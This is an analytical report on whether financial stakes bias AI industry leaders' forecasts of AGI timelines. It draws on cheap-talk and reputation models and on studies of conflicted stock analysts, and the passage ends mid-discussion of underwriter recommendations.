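# Do financial incentives bias industry forecasts of AI capability timelines?

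## What is being forecast, who has a stake, and what counts as bias

A capability forecast, or timeline, is a prediction of when AI will be able to do a specified thing. The forecasts that attract the most attention are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive work, though nearly everyone defines it a little differently. Many of the best-known AGI forecasts come from people who run, work for or invest in AI companies. These people often gain if others believe their forecasts, and critics suspect that this biases what they predict.

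In late 2026 the leaders' dates are very close. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, so roughly 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a Wall Street Journal profile summarised in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, bases his date on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's capabilities and the computing power behind it. He wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), that if these laws hold for another year or two, we will probably get what he calls powerful AI, a datacenter's worth of geniuses. That points to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

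OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the September release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in December and said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI progress outruns human control and understanding.

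Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a simpler explanation for such talk. The companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off," he told Barfield for *Startups and academics clash* (2025). Barfield found that many researchers regard the claims as marketing.

### The charge of hype

Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, from February 2025, makes the journalistic version of the charge. It argues that "a few years away" is a convenient forecast because it is near enough to excite people but far enough off that they will have forgotten the promise by then, so the forecaster can make it again.

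Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary product hype, which is short-lived because the product soon arrives or disappoints. Deep hype is about a transformation of civilisation at some undefined later time, so nobody can check the promise now, and attention and investment keep coming in the meantime. He argues that the vagueness is itself useful because investors who want quite different things can all commit to the same vision. He gives venture capital a central role because venture funds back companies that have no profits yet and depend on a story about future markets.

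Both versions identify a motive for bias, but neither shows that the forecasts are wrong, since a forecaster can profit from a forecast that turns out to be right. Belsunces Gonçalves analyzes the statements and documents of AGI's promoters and does not compare forecasts with outcomes.

The recent dates also don't fit the charge well. If leaders were just renewing an old promise, the predicted date would get about a year later every year. In January 2025 Amodei expected models better than humans at almost everything within two or three years, or around 2027, and his June 2026 statement gives nearly the same date. Earlier in 2026 Hassabis gave a window of three to five years, and in October he shortened it to two to three, although Kanchwala cautions that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. A forecast can keep the same date and still be wrong, so forecasts that have come due are separate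 evidence.

### What makes a forecast checkable

To check a forecast, a reader needs a definition of the event, a date and ideally a probability. Altman's "eve of the singularity" has none of them. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date, so a reader in 2035 could not mark the statement right or wrong.

The response to Brockman's claim shows that without an agreed definition, people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, even after it supposedly has. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, but elsewhere the company has described it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation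 at the University of Sydney, asked which humans, and smarter at what. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the same magazine he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which led Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, to treat the term as marketing. Altman has described it in nearly the same way.

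Hassabis comes closer to a checkable forecast. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. But he doesn't give a probability, and "expects" could mean 55% or 95%, which makes his forecast hard to score. One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave 60%. If the same forecaster makes twenty forecasts at 60% and only five come true, instead of the expected twelve, the probabilities were too high.

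The definition alone can move a forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, gives an example from a large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to deploy those machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing the question's wording shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

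We can't assume that financial incentives explain the nineteen-year gap between Hassabis's forecast of 2028 and the survey's forecast of 2047. Part of the gap, perhaps most of it, may exist because Hassabis and the survey respondents were answering different questions.

### What counts as bias

Bias is average error in one direction, as distinct from scatter around the truth. Each forecast's error is the forecast date minus the actual date, and a group's bias is the mean of its members' errors. A negative bias means the group's forecasts were too early on average.

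Suppose AGI, on some agreed definition, arrives in 2035. Three forecasters who said 2029, 2030 and 2031 have errors of −6, −5 and −4 years, so their bias, or average error, is −5 years and their scatter is small. Three others who said 2028, 2035 and 2042 have errors of −7, 0 and +7 years. Their bias is zero, even though two of them missed by more than anyone in the first group. Averaging the forecasts cancels the second group's errors but leaves the first group's average five years too early. Forecasters who share a stake may all err in the same direction, so similar dates from five company leaders may provide little more information than a date from one.

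### Who gains from which date

A financial stake is money that a forecaster or their employer gains or loses depending on what others believe about AI progress. The obvious stakes favour forecasts of early dates, but there are others.

| Who | What depends on belief | Date that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Founders raising money | Company valuation, terms of the next funding round | Earlier |
| Staff with equity | The price of their shares | Earlier, at least until they sell |
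| Chip makers | Orders for hardware ahead of demand | Earlier |
| Investors who publish forecasts | The value of what they hold, and the price of what they still want to buy | Earlier for holdings, later for companies they have yet to buy into |
| Companies wary of regulation | Freedom from new rules | Later or vaguer, but earlier if they expect rules that would burden rivals more |
| Companies wary of alarming customers | Sales and public goodwill | Later or milder |
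| Sceptics | Book sales, reputation, grants for rival approaches | Later |
| Safety groups | Donations, grants, political attention | Earlier |

The last two rows matter because critics of the industry often treat everyone outside it as neutral. An independent forecaster has no direct financial stake in AI companies, but a professor who has spent ten years saying that current methods will fail stands to lose credibility if they succeed. A charity that warns of imminent danger raises less money when the danger looks distant.

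Some of these stakes are easy to see. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan in which AI systems might be doing a considerable share of its research alongside its own staff by March 2028. On the same day it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. In *奥特曼押注2028* ("Altman bets on 2028", 2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 doubted that this was coincidence and remarked that OpenAI tends to pair big corporate steps with a grand narrative. The timing is decent evidence that OpenAI had a motive to publish a date, but it is no evidence about whether OpenAI believes the date or whether the date is wrong.

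Huang has been franker than most about the chip maker's interest, complaining that sceptics are scaring people out of investing in AI. Maney (2026), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*, quotes this remark to argue that the executives have scared people themselves. Maney, who advises companies on how to build new markets, thinks the public adopts a technology when it works reliably and people can see why they need it, and that forecasts of mass unemployment within five years produce weak demand or a backlash. His evidence is a handful of historical comparisons, such as the Segway and nuclear power, so it is suggestive at best. But if he is even partly right, a chief executive who cared only about next year's sales would often do better with a less dramatic forecast.

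It is harder to tell whether the leaders' warnings serve their companies' interests. Amodei described exponential progress as a reason to slow down in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), and Altman said in December that governments will need to limit how fast and how far AI may improve itself. These statements could be against the companies' interests, since they might lead to limits on the companies. Kersting interprets them as a sales pitch that the technology is so dangerous that only these companies can operate it, and that their audience now depends on them. Under either interpretation, leaders would forecast an early date and attach a warning, so we can't tell from the warning which interpretation is correct.

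A financial stake does not determine a person's forecast. In early 2025, Yann LeCun told reporters that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, even though he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the companies scaling them up.

### Three ways a stake and a skewed forecast can go together

A founder might say in public that AGI will arrive in 2029 when an unbiased reading of the evidence would give 2036. She could have reached the earlier date in at least three ways.

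She may privately think 2036 and say 2029 because the earlier date helps her raise money. This is *strategic distortion*, saying something other than what one believes for personal gain. Her public statements then don't match what she says in private, the commitments she signs or how she spends money.

Or she may really believe the 2029 date because she has spent years pitching the company, watching its best demonstrations and owning a large part of it. This is *sincere over-optimism*, which means believing what is in one's financial interest to believe. Her emails match her speeches, but a sign of the bias is that her dates move earlier once she acquires the stake.

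The third possibility is that she held her 2029 forecast before she had any stake, and founded the company because of it. This is *selection*, the tendency of people who already expect fast progress to join, found or fund AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that selection might explain the gulf between industry and academia, since someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to work where people are putting large resources into them. If investors also favour the founders with the earliest forecasts, the industry's average forecast will be early even if every founder is honest and none has changed her mind.

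The published forecast is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A penalty for false statements might restrain the first founder but would not affect the second. Taking away the third founder's shares would not change her forecast.

### Why a gap between insiders and outsiders does not prove bias

Outsiders tend to expect slower progress. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Barfield reported in March 2025, more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Calling the difference between outsiders' and insiders' forecasts the insiders' bias assumes that the outsiders are right.

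Until the event happens, a gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts cannot by itself show how biased either group is. Suppose insiders forecast 2029 on average and outsiders forecast 2039 for the same event. The ten-year gap is the difference between the two groups' biases, whatever the true date. If the event happens in 2039, the insiders were ten years too early and the outsiders were exactly right. If it happens in 2029, the insiders were exactly right and the outsiders were ten years too late. If it happens in 2034, the insiders were five years too early and the outsiders five years too late.

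Industry insiders see models before release, know what the next training run will cost, and can watch how much of their own research AI is already doing. Sarma and colleagues regard the share of research done by AI as the most relevant early indicator of rapid capability gains, and they judge the leading labs best placed to track it. Outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs, and their estimates would be far less reliable. The people with the strongest motive to exaggerate are therefore also among the best informed, so ignoring their forecasts would discard useful information, even though accepting them in full may introduce bias.

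The RAND researchers note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This makes it hard to explain all disagreement by stakes alone.

### Why alignment researchers need an answer

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its methods have to be usable before the systems that need them arrive, so a researcher's choice of project implies a forecast of when those systems will arrive, even if she never writes it down.

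Suppose a small team must choose, at the start of 2027, between a theoretical programme that takes eight years and a set of monitoring tools for current models that takes eighteen months. If AGI arrives in 2029, the theory will be finished six years too late. If AGI arrives in 2040, the theory would have been ready in time, and a team that chose the tools would have spent its effort on models that went out of use long before. Correcting for a biased source might move the expected date by a few years, which can be enough to reverse the choice. The team also needs more than a single best guess, because even a 20% chance of AGI in 2029 may justify some quick work when the stakes are high.

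Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than as dates to optimise around. They concede that if the lab leaders' forecasts of one to four years are right, events may overtake much of that preparation. A government can prepare for several scenarios at once, but a team of six doesn't have enough people to cover them all, so it has to decide how much weight to give the early dates. Many of the people who forecast those dates have a financial stake in the outcome.

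## Theory: how a financial stake changes what a forecaster says

A company leader who forecasts AGI by 2029 knows more than an alignment team hearing the forecast, and may gain from being believed. Game theorists have found that how much a listener in this position can learn depends mostly on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that is free, non-binding and unverifiable. An executive's remark in an interview that AGI is three years away comes close. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender privately learns the true state of the world and sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. Each understands the other's interests, and in equilibrium each does the best they can given what the other does.

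In the simplest version, the state is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Here t measures how near AGI is, so 0 means forty years away, 0.5 means twenty years away and 1 means now. The listener chooses an estimate a and wants it to match t, so her loss is (a − t)². The sender wants her estimate to be a little higher, at t + b, so his loss is (a − t − b)². The gap b is the conflict of interest. If b = 1/20, the sender wants the listener to think AGI is two years nearer than it is.

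Smith's *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on company disclosure, shows that the same preferences, and so a moderate gap like this, can arise when someone gains as the listener's estimate rises but loses when it is wrong. If he gains k for each unit of the listener's estimate, a, and loses the square of its distance from the true value, t, he maximises ka − (a − t)², and his favourite estimate is t + k/2. A founder might fit this description if optimism raises her share price now but a large error would lose her customers and credibility later.

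The sender can't credibly report the exact number. If the listener believed every number, a sender who knew that AGI was twenty years away would say eighteen. If the listener expected this and added two years, the sender would say sixteen, and the listener would then add four. However many years the listener adds, the sender would subtract two more.

Only a small set of broad messages can remain credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Smith compares these messages to "buy", "hold" and "sell" stock recommendations, or to a manager's report that a project is going well, with no details.

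The boundary between two intervals falls where a sender is indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise he and the senders just beside him would all send the better one. The listener, who knows only the interval, picks its midpoint as the estimate. So the estimate the boundary sender wants the listener to make, t + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4b.

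With b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13. Four intervals won't fit, since the extra lengths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The two sides can therefore do no better than three messages.

| Message | True nearness | Years until AGI | Listener's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
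| "Far off" | 0 to 0.13 | 35 to 40 | 37 years |
| "Some way off" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 21 to 35 | 28 years |
| "Near" | 0.47 to 1 | 0 to 21 | 11 years |

There are also worse equilibria. In one, called babbling, the sender's words have no connection to the truth and the listener ignores them. Economists usually focus on the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it before the sender learns the truth.

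As the gap b grows, the sender can credibly send fewer distinct messages. Once b reaches 1/4, or ten years on this scale, nothing the sender says is credible. The same is true of a sender who wants the highest estimate whatever the truth is. If two messages led to different estimates, he would always send the one that led to the higher estimate, so the listener would learn nothing from it. A founder who plans to sell her shares next month is close to this case, while one who will spend ten years building what she promised probably has a smaller gap.

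### What a listener can and can't recover

If a listener knows the gap, her errors average out to zero. Her estimates of 37, 28 and 11 years, weighted by how often she hears each message, average 20 years, as do the true dates. But she can't recover the detail that the sender left out, so her typical error (the root mean square) is about five years. A biased source is still well worth listening to, because her typical error would be eleven and a half years if she heard nothing.

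The lost detail hurts the sender too. He loses b², or 0.0025, because the listener's estimates are on average b lower than he would like, and a further 0.016 because they are imprecise. If he could commit to telling the truth, he would lose only the 0.0025. So a company with a modest stake might do better if it could prove what it knows, perhaps by letting outsiders inspect its unreleased models.

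The listener learns more from "far off", which narrows the date to a window of about five years, than from "near", which leaves a window of 21 years. A sender who gains from early dates has little reason to say "far off" unless it is true. The exact widths depend on all dates being equally likely beforehand. If the sender is a sceptic who gains from late dates, "near" is the more informative message.

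A sender's claim can be literally false without misleading the listener. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of the theory and its experiments, ask what senders in the top interval would say. "The state lies between 0.47 and 1" is stilted, and it would be more natural for all of them to claim the maximum. Nearly all of them would then literally be lying, but an experienced listener would still understand the claim as "somewhere in the top interval". If AI leaders talk this way, "AGI in two years" is a conventional phrase for "fairly soon", and the difference between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2029 carries little information.

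Knowing the sender's bias helps less when the decision is yes or no. Suppose an investor will fund a company only if AGI is less than twenty years away. A sender with a two-year gap wants the money whenever AGI is less than 22 years away, so he says "near" whenever that is true. The investor knows this, but after hearing "near" her best estimate is eleven years, so she funds the company. She can't pick out the cases where AGI is really 21 years away. As a result, she funds the company 55% of the time, compared with 50% if she had full information. An alignment team choosing between quick tools and a long theoretical programme has the same problem, because it can't offset a slightly early forecast by choosing a slightly longer programme.

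People may be more candid than this implies. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) note in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that participants in communication experiments persistently share more information than the theory predicts.

### When lying has a cost

In pure cheap talk, lying carries no penalty. Blume and colleagues also describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which larger lies carry larger penalties, whether from conscience, lawsuits or later embarrassment. Senders then exaggerate by a predictable amount. If the penalty is k times the square of the lie's size, a sender exaggerates by b/k, where b is the sender's bias, because beyond that point the added penalty exceeds the added gain.

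With a gap of two years, the sender exaggerates by six months if k = 4 and by eight years if k = 1/4. The stake is the same in both cases, but k, the penalty for lying, is lower in the second. The penalty is high for a definite forecast about next year, because everyone will soon see whether it was right, and low for a vague forecast about the 2030s.

A listener who knows b and k can subtract the exaggeration and recover the truth exactly, but one who takes the forecast at face value is wrong by the full amount of the exaggeration. This calculation works only if there is no limit on how far a sender can exaggerate, and nobody can forecast that AGI will arrive earlier than today. Senders who already believe it is close therefore have little room to exaggerate, and their forecasts bunch together at the earliest dates people will still accept.

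### When the listener doesn't know the motive

So far we have assumed that the listener knows how the speaker's interests differ from hers. In practice, she often can't tell whether an executive is promoting a company or reporting what he thinks. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied this problem for investors who are unsure about a stock analyst's incentives. They found that any such uncertainty prevents the analyst from fully revealing what he knows. They also found that, under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly deliver bad news but not good news.

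For example, suppose a listener thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and that a forecaster is equally likely to be honest or a promoter. An honest forecaster knows the answer and reports it, while a promoter always says "near". Out of 100 such forecasters, 75 will say "near" (all 50 promoters and 25 honest ones), and AGI will in fact be near in 50 of those 75 cases. So after hearing "near", the listener should put the probability that AGI is near at 67%. After hearing "far", she can be certain it is far, because only an honest forecaster would say so. If only one forecaster in ten is a promoter, hearing "near" raises the probability to 91%, still below the 100% that would be justified if she knew the forecaster was honest.

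Honest insiders who forecast early dates are hard to believe because a promoter would say the same thing. Even a lab scientist with excellent evidence for 2029 can't fully convince outsiders. Forecasts that go against the speaker's financial stake are easier to believe. For example, listeners had good reason to think LeCun meant his doubts about scaling, because he voiced them while working at Meta. This doesn't show that he was right, since the model covers only whether forecasters report what they know.

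### Several audiences, several forecasters

AI companies talk to investors, customers, recruits and governments, and may want each to believe something different. Addressing them all at once can make a company's public statements more honest. Smith describes a model by Gigler in which a company is about to sell shares and also faces a competitor. The company wants investors to think demand for its product is high, so that it can raise the same money by selling fewer shares. But it wants the competitor to think demand is low, so that the competitor produces less. Nothing it told either one privately would be credible. When both hear the same message, the company's reasons to overstate and understate demand partly offset each other, so the message can be informative.

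An AI company that wants investors to expect AGI soon and regulators to expect it later is in a similar position. A statement that both will hear deserves more trust than a private pitch to either. Wolitzky points out an exception. A sender who shares one listener's interests but is very biased toward another can be honest with the first in private, but may be unable to say anything credible in public. An alignment researcher whom a lab engineer trusts might therefore learn more from a private conversation with the engineer than from the company's announcements.

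In some models, a listener can learn the truth by asking several forecasters and responding to any disagreement with a conclusion that they all dislike. Wolitzky thinks these equilibria aren't very robust. When the forecasters' biases are large, the equilibria break down if there is even a small chance that a forecaster is honestly mistaken. Comparing forecasts also doesn't help much if the forecasters have the same evidence and the same stake, as company leaders may.

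A listener may learn more by asking a forecaster to compare two outcomes. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good he sells, so he can credibly say which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an executive who wants everyone to be excited about AI in general may be a poor source on when AGI will arrive but a good one on whether AI will automate mathematics before robotics. This works only if the executive has no favourite. Wolitzky doubts that the result would survive even slight preferences between the goods, and a company that sells coding tools has a strong preference about which AI capabilities people get excited about.

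### Reputation and publicity

Forecasters also care about their reputations. If they expect to make many forecasts, being believed in the future can be worth more to them than what they would gain by exaggerating now, but only if the forecast is tested soon enough. Suppose a founder gains $10 million from an exaggerated forecast and faces a 50% chance of losing $30 million in future business when it fails. If she discounts the future at 10% a year and the forecast fails next year, the expected loss is worth $13.6 million today, which is more than she gains. If it fails in ten years, the expected loss is worth only $5.8 million today, so she expects to profit by exaggerating.

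Reputation can also distort forecasts when nobody has a financial stake in the outcome. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, forecasting contests and bias in a single model. In the reputational part, a forecaster wants people to think she is well informed. Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040, her own evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2035. An audience that assumes she is honest would infer from this forecast that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects AGI in 2035, and if it arrives then, evidence that pointed to 2030 will look poor. She would rather they infer that her evidence pointed to 2035, so she says 2037 or 2038.

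The forecaster has shaded her forecast toward the consensus. If the audience works out what she is doing, shading no longer benefits her, and the only remaining effect is a less precise forecast, much as in the cheap talk model. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators expected honesty.

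Concern for reputation can push a forecast toward the date the forecaster's audience expects. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2040 has a reason to name an earlier date at a company where everyone expects it in 2028, and a later date in a university department where everyone expects it in 2060. Concern for reputation could therefore widen the gap between industry and academic forecasts even if nobody owned shares.

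Publicity, by contrast, pushes forecasters apart. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information but gain new clients if their forecast was the most accurate in the last period. Suppose ten forecasters agree that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, a 50% chance in the 2030s and a 30% chance later, and that those who name the right period share the press attention equally. If all ten say "the 2030s", each can expect 5% of the attention. One who switches to "before 2030" has a 20% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep switching until two say before 2030, five say the 2030s and three say later, when each can expect 10%. An outsider would think they were deeply divided, even though they all still believe the same probabilities.

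Laster and colleagues also predicted that the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity would stray furthest from the consensus. They tested the model on twenty years of growth forecasts from a survey called Blue Chip Economic Indicators. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly strayed far from it, and the distance varied by industry as predicted. This is decent evidence for the model, though stubborn differences of opinion could produce a similar pattern. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* gives another reason for caution, which is that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much when news arrives, including people who don't call themselves professional forecasters and presumably have less publicity to gain.

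The publicity model doesn't fit the AI company leaders very well. It implies widely scattered dates, and theirs fall within a couple of years of each other. Shared evidence, a shared stake or a wish not to stand out would each explain this clustering better. The model may be more useful for commentators who make their living from attention, some of whom forecast AGI next year and others never. Their errors would partly cancel in an average, but not if journalists mostly quote the earliest dates.

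### Selection

Stock analysts choose which companies to follow. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found that analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable. Those with a poor opinion of it mostly stayed silent, so the published forecasts were too optimistic as a group. The data covered 523 analysts and 3,774 companies (Stanford University, *The Trouble with Good News*).

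Insiders and outsiders can make different forecasts even if nobody lies or is swayed by money. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and people's honest estimates follow a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of eight years, so the population as a whole is unbiased. Now suppose everyone whose estimate is earlier than 2040 goes to work for an AI company and everyone else stays out. The average of the lower half of a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations below the centre, so the insiders' average estimate is about 2033.6, more than six years too early. The outsiders' average is about 2046.4, too late by the same amount, which makes the gap between the two groups nearly thirteen years.

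Stronger selection increases the skew. If an investor hears ten founders drawn at random from the whole population and funds the one with the earliest date, that date will on average be about twelve years too early. People who come to expect later dates and leave the industry add to the effect, because the insiders' average no longer includes them. Stock analysts similarly stop covering unprofitable companies, according to *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016), which treats analysts' choices of what to cover as information about what they expect. By the same reasoning, the movement of well-informed researchers into or out of AI companies may itself be evidence about timelines.

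The skew arises because people take their own estimates at face value. If an insider realised that she had been drawn into the field by an unusually early estimate, she could move her estimate toward those of equally well-informed people who stayed out. If all insiders did this properly, most of the skew would disappear.

### What the theory predicts for AI

A financial stake should bias forecasts more when they are vague or can't be checked soon. The same executive should be more accurate about next year's benchmark scores than about AGI, and should prefer undefined terms. Research on stock analysts gives this some support. In *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) found that analysts affiliated with a company's underwriters were more favourable than others in their growth forecasts and recommendations, but not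 generally in their earnings forecasts, which investors can check sooner. Hefei Wang, a finance researcher, found that affiliated analysts' recommendations performed worse as uncertainty rose. For AI, a fair test has to compare insiders with independent forecasters on the same question, because everyone makes larger errors about distant events. If insiders are just as skewed on precise one-year forecasts as on vague, distant ones, strategic distortion becomes a less likely explanation.

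Companies that distort their forecasts on purpose are also likely to tell different audiences different things. A company might tell investors 2028 but tell a regulator that timelines are uncertain, or give a date in a speech but omit it from documents for which it is legally liable. Sincere believers and people who joined the company because of their beliefs have no reason to do this, although they may stress different parts of the same view.

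If a financial stake biases forecasts, they should change when the stake does. Forecasters might predict earlier dates before a funding round or a stock market listing, and later dates after they leave a company and sell their shares. A larger stake should also produce a larger bias. *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that analysts' recommendations were more favourable where their conflicts of interest were greater. Timing alone is weak evidence in AI, because companies tend to raise money just after a technical advance, when an honest forecaster would also choose an earlier date. Comparing changes in insiders' forecasts with changes in independent forecasts over the same months would help to separate the effect of the stake from that of the advance.

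These predictions can distinguish between the ways a stake and a skewed forecast may go together.

| What to observe | Strategic distortion | Sincere over-optimism | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Later dates than in public | Same as in public | Same as in public |
| Statements to different audiences | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| After gaining a stake | Dates move earlier at once | Dates drift earlier | No change |
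| After losing the stake | Dates move later at once | Dates drift later, if at all | No change |
| When checking becomes quick and clear | Most of the bias goes | Some bias remains until feedback corrects it | Some bias remains until feedback corrects it |

The average error alone can't separate them, or even show that anyone has made a mistake. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction worse. Suppose a safety team thinks that preparing a year too late is three times as bad as preparing a year too early. If the harm grows in proportion to the error, the best single date to plan around is the one by which the team thinks AGI has a 25% chance of having arrived. That date will usually be too early, even if the team's probabilities are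 exactly right. Publishing the whole distribution would avoid the confusion, because readers could see both the team's median and the earlier date it chose to plan for.

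## Observational studies of stock analysts with conflicts of interest

If the theory is right, a financial stake should bias forecasts most when nobody can check them soon. Stock analysts are a good test of this because they publish both opinions that can be checked soon and opinions that can't about the same company, and only some of them work for a bank that earns fees from that company. Most of this research is observational, meaning that researchers compared analysts with and without a stake but did not assign the stakes.

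### How a bank could profit from its analysts' opinions

In the 1990s, large American investment banks charged companies a fee to help them sell shares to the public, a service called underwriting. The banks' analysts also wrote research about many of the same companies for investors, who paid for it through commissions on their trades. Investors wanted this research to be accurate, while the companies wanted it to be favourable.

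Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys of executives whose companies were going public. About three quarters said that the quality of a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Winning a client also tended to bring later business. Lin and McNichols calculate that lead underwriters took part in 78% of their clients' later share offerings.

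Analysts' pay depended partly on their reputation among investors, measured by an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. It also depended on how much they helped the bankers. According to Michaely and Womack, analysts who helped win underwriting work could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. Michaely and Womack also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo that set out the bank's policy: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

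Analysts publish three main things about a company. A near-term earnings forecast is an estimate of profit per share for the current financial year or the next, and the company reports the actual figure within a year or two. A long-term growth forecast is an estimate of the annual growth rate of earnings over roughly five years. A recommendation is advice to buy, hold or sell the stock. Recommendations usually come without a time horizon or an expected return, so it is hard to show that one was wrong.

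### Comparing analysts of the same company

Lin and McNichols started with 2,400 sales of additional shares by publicly traded American companies between 1989 and 1994. Where they could, they took the last forecast or recommendation that the lead underwriter's analyst published before the sale. They paired it with the one closest in date from an unaffiliated analyst, whose bank had not underwritten the company's shares. The two had to be no more than sixty days apart, or a year for growth forecasts, which analysts publish less often. Because both analysts in a pair covered the same company, any difference between them can't come from one covering better companies than the other.

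| What the analyst published | Pairs | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Annual earnings growth over five years | 467 | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Average recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 |

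The differences in earnings forecasts are small enough to be due to chance, but the recommendations clearly differ. Underwriters' analysts rated 80% of the companies a buy or strong buy, compared with 61% for unaffiliated analysts. Underwriters' analysts rated 0.7% a sell or strong sell, compared with 5.8% for unaffiliated analysts.

Growth forecasts fall in between. The average gap was about half a percentage point and only marginally significant, although a test of the typical pair gave stronger evidence of a gap. If a company earns $1 a share today, the affiliated forecast implies $2.62 in five years and the unaffiliated one $2.56. Lin and McNichols doubt that such a small difference can explain the gap in recommendations.

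Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) found a much larger gap in growth forecasts, about four percentage points, which would turn the $2.56 into $3.02. But they did not match analysts by company, and Lin and McNichols suspect that underwriters' analysts covered more small companies, which tend to grow faster. I put more weight on the matched figure. Overall, there is strong evidence that a stake biases recommendations and modest evidence that it biases five-year growth forecasts.

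The theory predicts this pattern, but checking may not fully explain it. A recommendation affects the stock price more directly than an earnings forecast does, so companies may have cared more about recommendations. Companies also often prefer a low earnings forecast just before they announce results, because they can beat it. An analyst who wanted to please such a company had no reason to inflate the earnings forecast, whether or not anyone would check it.

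### Did the favourable ratings turn out to be right?

An underwriter's analyst might rate a company more favourably than other analysts do because she knows more about it. Before an offering, the bank investigates the company's business and finances, and by the 1990s banks often involved their analysts in this. Michaely and Womack reasoned that if better information explained the favourable ratings, the underwriters' recommendations should earn investors more than other analysts' did.

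"Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations" (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991, and found 214 buy recommendations in the year after each company's offering. Lead underwriters made 112 of them and other banks made 102. Over the next twelve months, the stocks that underwriters recommended did 5.3% worse than stocks of similar-sized companies, while the stocks that other banks recommended did 13.1% better.

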